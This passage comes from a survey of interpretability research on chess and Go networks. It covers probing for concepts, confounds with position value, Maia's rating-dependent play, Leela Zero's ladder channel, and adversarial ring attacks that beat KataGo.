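on the training positions, subtract the part that v predicts, and train the probe on the remainders εᵢ. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* applies this procedure to magnetic recordings of brain activity, subtracting the influence of eight variables from each sensor before trying to decode anything. The method keeps all the positions, but a straight-line fit leaves behind any part of the activations that depends on value in a more complicated way. Nor does it work well when the concept and value are closely related, because subtracting one then removes much of the other. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) reproduces this in a simulation, with 4,000 artificial cases at each level of correlation, and finds a level beyond which the adjustment stops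 helping. A researcher who regressed value out and found no trace of Stockfish's total score would have learned very little.

It is probably better to give the value estimate to the probe and leave the activations unchanged. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the general method in *Conditional probing* (2021). One probe receives only a baseline, here the value estimate, and a second probe also receives the activations. Since both have the value estimate, the activations can improve the prediction only by adding other information. In the illustrative case, the probe with the value estimate alone scores 0.49. If adding the activations raises the score to 0.80, they contain a good deal of information about threats that the value estimate does not.

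Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, puts ordinary probe scores on a related scale. The floor is the score that some declared set of simple information already allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The result is the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For a Stockfish term the ceiling is 1, because the board determines the term exactly. With a floor of 0.49, a probe that scores 0.60 covers only 0.11/0.51, or about 22%, of the distance from floor to ceiling. But a score below the floor doesn't show that the concept is absent. An early layer might contain information about threats before the network has formed any estimate of value, so a probe there could score 0.40 without using value at all. Conditional probing would detect that information, but comparing the score with the floor would not.

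Garg tried the scale on Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of Othello games. In Othello, players place discs and flip any opposing discs they trap, so a network that receives only the moves has to work out the colours. Garg's floor, which used information about who had placed each disc but ignored all the flips, predicted the contents of a square correctly 80% of the time. A linear probe for "black, white or empty" reached only 74%, which is poor evidence that the network keeps track of the board. When the labels were "mine, theirs or empty", a linear probe reached 99% and covered 92% of the distance from a similar floor to the ceiling, which is much stronger evidence.

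No published study of chess or Go appears to have used the value estimate as the baseline, although the calculation takes little extra work for anyone who already has the probes. Researchers would also have to choose which estimate to use. The network's final output is the obvious choice, but the network may have a different, provisional estimate at layer 10, and a probe there could pick up that estimate instead.

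### Changing the position or the activations

It is often impossible to change one chess concept in a position and leave everything else the same, which makes it hard to test the effect of that concept alone. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen in an absolute pin, which would expose its own king to check if it moved out of the way. Suppose that White has a rook on e1, Black has a queen on e7 and a king on e8, and nothing stands between the rook and the queen. White can capture the queen. To prevent the capture, a researcher might move the queen to another file, but then the rook attacks the king, and the position is illegal with White to move. Removing the rook reduces White's material by the equivalent of five pawns. Moving a white pawn to e4 blocks the capture, but it also changes the pawn structure and the rook's mobility, and Black's queen is no longer pinned. Each of these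 edits is likely to change the value estimate too.

Editing the board is still useful when the researcher can list the side effects and compare several edits that have only the intended effect in common. This takes chess knowledge and a lot of time. If three different ways of protecting a queen all change the same part of the activations, that part is probably related to the queen's safety.

The rules of chess don't constrain steering a network's activations along a probe's direction. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes how researchers can edit Othello-GPT's activations until a probe decodes a board that differs from the real one on a single square. Othello-GPT is trained to predict moves rather than to win, so there is less risk of confusing a concept with who is winning. McGrath and colleagues saw two difficulties with doing this with AlphaZero. The edit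 tests the part of the network that researchers believe encodes the concept, which is not quite the concept itself, and it may produce activations so unusual that later layers no longer work properly.

This test may not rule out the value confound either. If a probe's direction for threats consists partly of the direction for value, adding it to the activations will raise the value estimate as the researcher predicted, even if the rest of the direction does nothing. A comparison with random directions could show that the direction has an unusual effect, but not that the effect comes from threats. One could subtract the value direction first. If **t** is the threat direction and **u** the value direction, both of length 1, the remainder is **t** − (**t**ᵀ**u**)**u**. However, a network may store the same information in more than one direction, so the remainder may still carry information about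 value. For this reason, *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns against treating the removal of a single direction as proof that a network does or doesn't need something.

A more specific prediction would be harder to satisfy by accident. If a direction represents a threat to the queen, adding it to the network's activations should make the network favour moves that rescue the queen. A direction that represents only a worse position should not favour those moves in particular. Chess players can say in advance which moves answer which threat, so their knowledge helps design the test as well as choose the concept.

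### Information that a network has but may not use

Finding a concept with a probe does not show that the network uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and then probed for tense. For the simplest type of network, the probe was 82.2% accurate, compared with 82.4% when the training sentences had varied in tense and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from ready-made representations of words. When the networks had to learn their own, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%, still above chance. AlphaZero starts without ready-made representations, but it receives the whole board, and facts about the board may likewise pass through its layers unused.

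In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues compare probes with tests of whether a network uses a concept. They study Hex, in which players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Experts know many patterns that guarantee a connection. The simplest is the bridge, two stones that share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other. The team studied nine concepts on a 9×9 board. Seven concern connections or ladders, which are similar to ladders in Go. The other two are dead cells and captured cells, which are empty cells where a player has no reason to play. For example, neither player's stone can affect the result if placed on a dead cell.

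The team generated boards for each concept, about 2,000 to train a probe and 500 to test it. As a control, they shuffled the cells, which destroys the meaning of the pattern, and measured how much better the probe did on the real boards. They used another 100 boards per concept to test how the agent played. The agent came from earlier work by Andy Jones, with copies saved at 20 points in training. It was strong, winning 92% of its games as Black against MoHex, a leading conventional Hex program.

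Deciding what counts as using a concept was difficult. According to the study's supplement, AlphaZero does not favour faster wins, because its training rewards only the result. In one endgame, six moves led directly towards the win, but nearly every move had a value above 0.98, and in 49 of 100 continuations the agent took longer than necessary. It would have been unfair to require the agent to complete a bridge at once, so the team built positions in which completing the pattern was the only way to win. The agent passed more of these tests as training went on, and it generally began to pass them before the probes became accurate.

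This order makes sense if the tree search finds the winning reply before the network has learned the pattern. The policy network also improved during training when the team tested it without search. But in a forced test, the move that demonstrates the concept is also the winning move, so an agent that recognises winning moves, with no separate notion of a bridge, would pass. The confound therefore affects the test of behaviour as well as the probe.

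The results for dead and captured cells were worse. To pass, the agent had to avoid these cells for the rest of the game. At the end of training it still played on them in 25% of the tests, although the probes had become better at detecting them as the agent grew stronger. The team concluded that AlphaZero doesn't fully use these concepts. That may be right, but when the result is already certain, a wasted move doesn't change it, so the agent may have failed some tests because it had no incentive to avoid these cells. The team did not alter the activations and acknowledges that it hasn't shown a causal connection between what the probes found and how the agent plays.

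The clearest separation between having information and using it comes from Maia-2, a network that predicts the move a human player with a given rating would make. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. Because the position and the network's parameters stay the same, only the rating can explain the difference.

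They trained probes for 172 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. Average accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept it varied by only about half a percentage point across the ratings. But the share of positions where Maia-2 chose the best move rose from 14.4% in the lowest group of ratings to 89.4% in the highest. A researcher who looked only at the probes would not have known that the network's play had changed. Probe accuracy may be stable because Maia-2 processes the board in an initial stage that does not receive the rating. That stage could work out many of the concepts once, and the later layers could pass them on.

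To test whether the information was still usable at low ratings, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves and contains 8.2% of the parameters, separately for 71 of the concepts. Best-move accuracy in the lowest rating group rose to 82.8%, and it still reached 80.0% when the layer was trained only on activations from the highest rating. A final layer trained on one concept mostly made play worse in positions about other concepts, so the retraining had not simply produced a better player. The results show that the low-rating activations contain enough information to find the right move, but the original network may never have used them the way the retrained layer does.

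Jiao and colleagues therefore also left the parameters unchanged and amplified sparse features that tend to be active when a concept is present. Best-move accuracy in the lowest group rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features, while the accuracy of the probes changed by less than one percentage point on average. This is better evidence that Maia-2's own later computations can act on the concepts. But random features are a weak comparison, because a feature that only made Maia-2 play as if the rating were higher would also raise accuracy more than random features would. A stricter comparison would amplify the features for one concept in positions that depend on another, as Jiao and colleagues did with the retrained final layers.

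## Whether the same concepts appear in other chess networks

If AlphaZero's human-like concepts come from chess itself, they should also appear in networks with different designs and training. Hammersborg and Strümke's replication can't settle this, because their Leela networks share AlphaZero's design. Other researchers have examined networks that differ more: the small network in modern Stockfish, a transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations, and transformers trained to imitate human players.

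### Stockfish's own network

Since version 12, Stockfish has been able to evaluate positions with a small neural network instead of its hand-written formula. Version 14.1 contained both, so *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) could compare them on the same 100,000 positions. Pálsson and Björnsson modelled each evaluation as a weighted sum of the formula's 13 terms. They estimated each term's contribution using its Shapley value, which is the average rise in r² from adding the term to every possible combination of the others.

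| Term | Network | Hand-written formula |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |

"Winnable" lowers the score in endings that are hard to win. Since it adjusts the score, its size depends partly on who is ahead, so its high value may partly reflect the confound between concepts and winning. The paper also reports that the 13 terms explain less than half of the variation in the network's evaluation. But the Shapley values of a model should add up to its r², and those for the network add up to 0.75, so it is hard to say how much the two evaluations disagree overall.

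Among the important terms, the network and the formula differ most on king safety, which contributes less than a quarter as much to the network's evaluation as to the formula's. Pálsson and Björnsson think the network has found a better way to judge king safety, rather than ignoring it. In positions where the two evaluations gave opposite sides a clear advantage, they found that the formula often exaggerated the danger of an immediate attack by a rook or queen. McGrath and colleagues could not rule out the same explanation for a low probe score in AlphaZero. Pálsson and Björnsson's finding is some evidence for it in the network they studied, but it is only suggestive, because a network that was just better at estimating who is winning would also have looked better in those positions.

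Linear probes gave a result closer to AlphaZero's. Pálsson and Björnsson probed the network's input and its first hidden layer, and the probes predicted every concept better from the hidden layer. The score for "winnable" rose more than fourfold, while the score for space barely changed. They didn't probe deeper layers because the network then splits into eight branches and uses only one, depending on how many pieces remain.

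The network also detected forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote in positions where the formula would have needed a search. Pálsson and Björnsson point out that the network has no policy, so a network can learn to detect such threats without learning to predict moves. It may detect them by recognition alone, as with AlphaZero's mate threats.

Pálsson and Björnsson measured how much individual concepts matter for playing strength in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024). They retrained Stockfish's network six times, each time leaving out every position that contained one concept, and had each retrained version play 9,000 games against the normal one. The version trained without positions where only one player had a queen was 31.6 Elo points weaker. Leaving out positions where only one player had a pair of bishops lowered the rating by 21.7 points,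 and doing the same for knights lowered it by 10.0. As a control, they left out positions with exactly five pawns on dark squares, a concept nobody would expect to matter, and the loss of 1.8 points was within the margin of error.

Probes read the bishop pair and the knight pair from the normal network almost equally well, although the bishop pair was worth about twice as much. Across all six concepts, the accuracy of linear probes had a correlation of 0.69 with the loss in strength, which is not statistically significant with so few concepts. The drop in accuracy when the network had trained without the concept correlated more strongly with that loss, at 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for probes that were small neural networks. So a concept may not be equally important to two chess networks even if their probe scores for it are similar.

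### A transformer that plays without search

Ruoss and colleagues, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), trained transformers on Stockfish's evaluations of millions of positions. The largest model has 270 million parameters and 18 layers, and plays at grandmaster level without search. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), probed this model for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre, open files and diagonals, and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away. They used labelled positions from the Strategic Test Suite, which contains 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme.

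The researchers also wanted to know whether the network had learned the concepts or only familiar arrangements of pieces. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start, memorised openings are of little use, but concepts such as the outpost still apply. Players rated above 2200 therefore labelled 240 Chess960 positions for the study, 40 for each concept.

Lomasov and colleagues used three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15: a sparse direction along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it, an ordinary linear classifier, and a small neural network that took the activations for the whole input. The sparse direction worked best, with up to 85.7% accuracy on standard positions. Accuracy was highest in the early layers and typically fell to between 50% (the level of guessing) and 65% by layer 15. When they trained the probes on standard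 chess and tested them on Chess960, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%.

They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and moves from human-like concepts towards "alien representations" in its deeper layers, but the measurements have more ordinary explanations.

The high scores in early layers may be weak evidence of what the network has learned. Two of the six concepts are pawn advances on one side of the board or the other, and the linear probes read the activations at the place in the input that holds the network's chosen move. If that move advances the a-pawn, a probe at layer 2 may be reading the move itself. Lomasov and colleagues don't report probes on the raw input or on an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the 85.7% depends on what the network learned.

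The fall by layer 15 also does not show that concepts unfamiliar to humans have replaced the human ones. The probe scores for threats and material fell in AlphaZero's later layers too, perhaps because the network had already used that information. A transformer near its output no longer needs to represent why a move is good if it has already computed how good the move is.

The information may also still be there in a form that linear probes detect poorly. Pálsson and Björnsson demonstrated this with a network that compresses a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstructs it. During training, a linear probe became worse at detecting from the 32 numbers whether White had a queen, even though the network reconstructed the position almost perfectly. Lomasov and colleagues did try a neural probe, but it scored only 57% to 67% on standard positions, below both linear methods, so it was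 too weak to show that the information has gone.

Across the six concepts and three probes, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points on Chess960, with an average of 7.6, which is less than the 10% to 20% drop given in the paper's abstract. The test set is also small. If a test used the 40 positions for one concept and 40 others, an accuracy of 75% would have a margin of error of more than nine points. Accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons, so the drop is probably real, but the differences between concepts are unreliable.

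Probes trained only on Chess960 positions often did worse on Chess960 than probes trained on standard chess. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that these positions are harder for the network to interpret. But cross-validation left fewer than 200 positions for training, and a linear probe has 1,024 weights to fit, so a shortage of examples alone could explain the worse performance.

A network trained only on standard chess should also show some decline. A 9-million-parameter version was rated 2054 in standard blitz on Lichess but only 1539 in Chess960, and *Amortized Planning* attributes the difference to the unfamiliar positions. If the network picks a poor move more often in Chess960, the activations for that move may be unrelated to the plan the expert labelled.

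A network that plays worse in unfamiliar positions may still have learned more than memorised patterns. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar transformer without Chess960, and 99.36% of its moves in that variant were legal. It did play worse in Chess960 against opponents that search, coming fifth of six in a tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish, compared with third in standard chess. On Lichess, where it played people as well as programs, it was better than 48.5% of players in standard chess and 42.9% in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that the gap is smaller there because people rely on memorised openings too. If they are right, people also play worse when the pieces are shuffled, so the network's weaker play in Chess960 is poor evidence that it thinks differently from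 human players.

### Networks that imitate human players

Maia-3, a successor to Maia-2, predicts the move that a person with a given rating would play. It uses the Chessformer design, and its largest version predicts 57.1% of moves correctly in a standard test of about 884,000 positions from human games. The previous best was 55.9%, from a system more than four times as large that also used search. Because Maia-3 learned from human games, finding human concepts in it is weaker evidence about chess itself than finding them in AlphaZero. But researchers can vary the rating it imitates, as with Maia-2, to test ideas about what separates strong players from weak ones.

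Maia-3 represents a rating k as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers,

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k)/5000.

At a rating of 1000 the mixture is 80% "weak" and 20% "strong". At 2500 it is half of each.

*Chessformer* also looked for concepts in Maia-3 without starting from a list. The team trained a second network to break the activations of two layers into 8,192 sparse features, then looked at the positions and squares where a feature was most active. They published descriptions of 38 features, chosen by number rather than clarity. Many match ideas that players have names for, such as a knight pinned by a bishop, or a king in danger of mate on the back rank. Others are narrower, such as an empty square next to a rook in the corner. The team could not interpret six of the 38 and only partly understood a seventh. The network as a whole is probably less interpretable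 than these results suggest, because the team picked two layers that had looked especially interpretable. They didn't test whether changing a feature changes the predicted move, and they call the work preliminary.

Litman's study of a single attention head shows how a plausible label can fail such a test. In *Fork around and find out part 1*, Litman proposed that the smallest version of Maia-3, a 5-million-parameter network, detects knight forks at a particular layer. Ablation seemed to confirm this, since removing one head in that layer lowered the raw score of the forking move by an average of 2.78 over 100 positions, while removing any other head in the layer changed it by at most 0.14.

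*Fork around and find out part 2* had already raised doubts. Litman altered positions so that the knight still gave check but no longer attacked the queen, and 71% of these moves became readable at the same layer. This suggested that the layer dealt with forcing moves in general. In *Fork around and find out part 3*, Litman tested forks by pawns, which chess players consider the same tactic as forks by knights. Removing the head raised the score of pawn forks slightly, by 0.10, so the head could not be a general fork detector.

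Further tests showed that the head affects many kinds of knight move. It supports good ones, especially those that make a real threat, and suppresses bad ones. Removing the head raised the scores of bad knight moves by 0.78 if they attacked nothing and by 0.27 if they attacked something. Litman therefore calls it a "knight move auditor" that mainly suppresses aimless moves, and compares this with de Groot's view that masters dismiss bad moves at a glance.

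Part of this result may follow from how Litman chose the moves. A "good" move was the network's own first choice, and a "bad" move was a low-ranked one to which it gave a probability of 2% or less. Any head that influences the network's choice will therefore tend to support the "good" moves and suppress the "bad" ones. Judging the moves with Stockfish would avoid this problem. Litman also tested Maia-3 only at a high rating, so nobody yet knows whether the head suppresses aimless moves less when the network imitates a beginner, as one would expect from the analogy with masters.

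In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, published in September 2026, Litman did vary the rating, in the version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters. It has eight layers of 16 attention heads. Litman removed each head in turn, at every rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, and measured how much the score of a move changed. The average depth of the computation is then

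Σ ℓ·m_ℓ / Σ m_ℓ,

where m_ℓ is the total size of the changes from removing heads in layer ℓ. For knight forks of the king and queen, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper between the lowest rating and the highest. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks it moved between 0.52 and 0.55 layers. It increased at every one of the 18 steps for all four pieces.

Greater confidence in good moves could have produced this pattern, so Litman also measured blunders, to which Maia-3 assigns lower probability as the rating rises. The computation for blunders also moved deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, so part of the shift is general and part is specific to knight forks. One early head contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating, while two later heads contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700.

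This fits what Jiao and colleagues found in Maia-2, where information about chess concepts was equally available at every rating. They also found that a probe trained at one rating stayed accurate at the others, so Maia-2 seems to store the information in much the same form at every rating. Both studies suggest that the rating changes how a network uses the information it has computed about the board, although the two networks have different designs.

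Litman notes that people also plan further ahead as they gain expertise, but a layer of a network does not correspond to a move in a calculation. If deeper layers calculated further ahead, long combinations should shift more than short ones. Litman compared the solutions of chess puzzles with the best alternative moves in the same positions. The solutions shifted by an extra 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, differences small enough to be chance. Sacrifices, which players often have to justify by calculation, showed no extra shift. More than half of the shift for knight forks came between ratings of 700 and 1100, where many players are still learning to notice a fork on the next move.

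## Go players' terms, ladders and surrounded groups as hypotheses about Go networks

Researchers studying Go networks have taken their hypotheses mainly from players' written comments on games, the way players read ladders, and what beginners learn about when a group is alive.

Players call the empty points next to a group its liberties. A group with only one liberty is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move. An empty space that a group encloses is an eye, and two eyes keep a group alive. A surrounded group that can't make two eyes is usually dead, though its stones may stay on the board until the end of the game.

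### Words from players' comments

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games until 2016. They used the 9,524 games on the standard 19×19 board, which have 458,182 comments with a median length of 14 words. They chose the 30 most common Go terms in the comments and labelled each position by whether its comment contained the term. For comparison, they did the same with 60 ordinary English words. They also wrote rules to find four patterns on the board (cuts, eyes, ladders and walls). They defined a wall, for example, as four adjacent stones of the same colour in a row.

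Tomlin and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of two policy networks. One had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play. They scored each probe by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random position whose comment contains a given word than to a random position whose comment does not. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows some of the results, each from the probe's best layer.

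| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | standard local sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | repeated capture and recapture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | enclosed empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
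| Me | another word for eye | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the ordinary words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. But the three highest scores belong to terms that people use mostly in the opening, so a probe could predict them fairly well from the number of stones on the board. The ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.89 in ELF OpenGo, higher than "joseki", but this doesn't show that the network has a concept of the word. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that the word scores well because it tends to occur alongside particular Go concepts.

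The low scores are just as hard to interpret. "Me" is a Japanese term for an eye, but most comments that contain it are presumably using the English pronoun. Reviewers also mention things that never happened in the game, and they leave out things that both players can see. Suppose that a network detected atari perfectly. If a fraction a of the comments with the word "atari" belonged to positions that contained one, and a fraction b of the other comments did too, the probe's AUC would be

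1/2 + (a − b)/2.

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.4 (invented figures), that is only 0.70. The real scores of 0.69 and 0.73 could therefore come from a network that represents atari very well, or from one that represents it badly but represents whatever makes reviewers mention it.

The scores depend heavily on the kind of label. Rule-based labels had an average AUC of 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the words. Across the words, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97. This does not show that self-play leads to the same concepts as imitation, because some words are easier to predict than others, whatever the network.

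Probes predict the rule-based patterns best from early layers and the words in comments best from later ones. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that the later layers contain abstractions similar to those in the comments. A simpler explanation may be that probes of later layers predict a comment's topic from the moves it is likely to discuss. A policy network's later layers represent good moves, and reviewers often discuss which move a player should have chosen. Tomlin and colleagues make no claim about what information the networks use.

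### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

Ladders give researchers a much more precise hypothesis than Go players' terms do. Each side has only one sensible move at every turn of the chase, and players know that the outcome depends on whether one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, stands in the path. A researcher can take a board with a ladder, add a single ladder breaker far from the fight, and know that the attacker's best move has become a bad one.

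*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) uses ladders to study Leela Zero, an open-source copy of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and a different program from the chess engine Leela. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, would have been a poor choice because a hand-written routine works out the ladders and gives its network the answers as input. Leela Zero's network receives only the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it is. It has 40 layers, each producing 256 channels, which are 19×19 grids of activations.

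Du generated 50 pairs of boards, with and without a breaker, and measured the probability that the policy network assigned to continuing the ladder. The average log probability was −0.925 (39.7%) without a breaker and −3.375 (3.4%) with one. The distant stone therefore affects the network's output even without search.

To find out where, Du ran the network on the board without a breaker and patched in activations from the board with one. The effect of a patch is

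(patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker),

where each term is the log probability of the ladder move. A patch that changes nothing scores 0%, and one that reproduces the whole effect of the breaker scores 100%. Patching channel 118 in the first five layers scored 79.9%. That takes the log probability from −0.925 to about −2.88, or from 39.7% to 5.6%, by replacing only 1,805 numbers. The next most important channel scored 15.7%.

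The signal also appears about as early as it could. Each convolution in Leela Zero combines a point with its immediate neighbours, and each layer has two convolutions, so information can move at most two points per layer. In one of Du's examples, information about the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the ladder move, and by layer 4 channel 118 already differs sharply between the two boards.

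Channel 118 may only signal that a stone lies in a certain direction, with later layers combining this signal with evidence of a ladder. Du says at one point that the channel contains the network's judgement of the ladder, but one of Du's own tests counts against this. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy network's preferences changed completely, while channel 118 stayed almost the same. The channel can't be simulating the chase, because that board had no ladder to simulate. The paired boards in the patching test differ by one stone, so any channel that carries information about that stone across the board would score highly. Adding a stone just off the ladder's path, where it doesn't help the defender, would show how specific the channel is.

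Human players also trace a diagonal to look for a breaker, so the network may well have learned a human shortcut, though not the move-by-move reading that defines a ladder. It hasn't learned the method in a general form. Go looks the same from all four sides, but Leela Zero has a separate mechanism for each of the four directions in which a ladder can run. Two of Du's collaborators found an early channel with a similar role for each of the other directions. Du also had to restrict the test to two starting lengths, because the network was much less accurate on shorter and longer ladders. Du attributes this to strong players seldom playing ladders out, which makes long ones rare in training.

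How the network produces and uses the signal is less clear. Du identified 154 channels in the first four layers that help form the signal, but together they accounted for only 31.5% of the breaker's effect. After the early layers, the computation spreads over much of the network.

Du also found from the weights of the policy network's last layers that Leela Zero uses the top edge of the board to store information about whether to pass, and that the third row from the bottom contributes to the decision. Du predicted that passing would be more likely on a board with attractive moves on that row than on the same board rotated, and it was two to three times as likely. Go knowledge would not have suggested this comparison, because to a Go player the rotated boards are the same position.

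### Rings of stones that KataGo misjudges

Leela Zero's failure on unusual ladders rarely affects its play, because such ladders hardly ever arise. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a failure in KataGo that an opponent can cause deliberately. They trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. In its search, the adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, and it learned only from its own moves. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

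The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The team blocked that trick and trained a new adversary, which won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, enough for KataGo to play well above the best human level. With ten million simulations per move, which take more than an hour on a good computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

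The adversary plays Go badly. It settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank, on a public server, and a novice on the team beat it. In a typical game it immediately falls far behind and places a small, apparently dead group. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that eventually form a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. The team's Go expert analysed one game and found that KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that someone with a few months' experience might find. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture.

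A program found the attack, but people needed Go knowledge to see what was wrong with KataGo's play. A person who knows about liberties and eyes can see that the ring is in danger and describe the mistake in a sentence. The expert, Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and then used the same plan without a computer to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. For comparison, the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026), in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, reported that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. According to the report, most observers had expected Shin to win one game at best.

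### Explanations of the error

David Wu, who created KataGo, has proposed an explanation. To judge a long group, the network has to combine information from its whole length, which it does by passing the information between neighbouring points. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, and the network cannot distinguish it from new information. It therefore counts the same liberties several times and evaluates the group as very safe.

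In a comment on Du's post, Wu argued that the network probably also counts eyes twice, and that researchers should study this first. Suppose a group has one eye, and the network passes a count of eyes from stone to stone, adding to it along the way. In a line of stones the eye is counted once, but in a ring the count returns to where it started and the eye is counted again. Groups with two eyes are always alive, so the network would have learned to treat a count of two as decisive. A large number of liberties is less decisive, since a group with many liberties can still be dead.

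Liberties are also harder to study because strong players count something slightly different from literal liberties. Wu describes "fighting liberties", the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture the group. Capturing a group with two liberties may take three moves if the opponent has to prepare before filling one of them. KataGo receives literal liberty counts as input, which makes a miscount of those less plausible, but the network would have to compute fighting liberties itself.

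The best evidence that the ring itself causes the error comes from comparing pairs of nearly identical boards. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and broke it by changing the colour of one or two stones, or by moving a stone one intersection. They chose changes that kept the best move and the fate of every group the same and altered the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently.

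They then compared the activations. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board between the ring and the broken ring. The same channels differed between the original KataGo and a later version that had trained on ring positions. The difference was fainter when the ring was safe for other reasons, and it disappeared when the ring was already broken and the team moved an unrelated stone.

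These controls make it likely that the channels respond to rings, but they don't show that the network counts anything twice. The team did not change the activations to see whether KataGo's evaluation would improve. The channels may only reflect an error that arises earlier, since the versions with and without the extra training begin to differ clearly at around layer 21. Using Du's procedure, a researcher could copy the two channels from the board with the broken ring into a run on the intact one, and check whether KataGo's evaluation then reflects the danger. No published study appears to have done this. Wu's idea about eyes suggests another test. If it is correct, a ring with nothing that resembles an eye should cause less error, because the network would have nothing to count twice.

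Recent work on KataGo has mostly examined its play or output rather than its internals. Husna and Müller (2025) compared KataGo's moves in endgame puzzles with perfect play. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measured how strongly groups on a board affect one another, partly from KataGo's predictions of who will own each point.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

If KataGo's error came from a single wrong rule about rings, some training on rings might correct it. In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings, many of them arranged by hand so that the same group appeared with different numbers of liberties or eyes. By May 2023 the original adversary no longer won when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won again with slightly different rings.

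In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried harder to fix the problem. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more ring positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the adversary. The table gives the results of ring attacks on each network, but the win rates aren't directly comparable because the adversaries had different amounts of training.

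| Network under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no training on rings | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New network with a transformer design | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat each adversary it trained against, and usually the earlier ones too. Each new adversary then found another kind of ring, one with a different size, location or group inside. To human players these differences are slight, and the rings are about equally easy to defend. This is good evidence that KataGo had not learned that a closed ring must meet the same conditions for life as any other group. It seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring. The training helped somewhat. An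 adversary that started from an early stage and trained only against the final version won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

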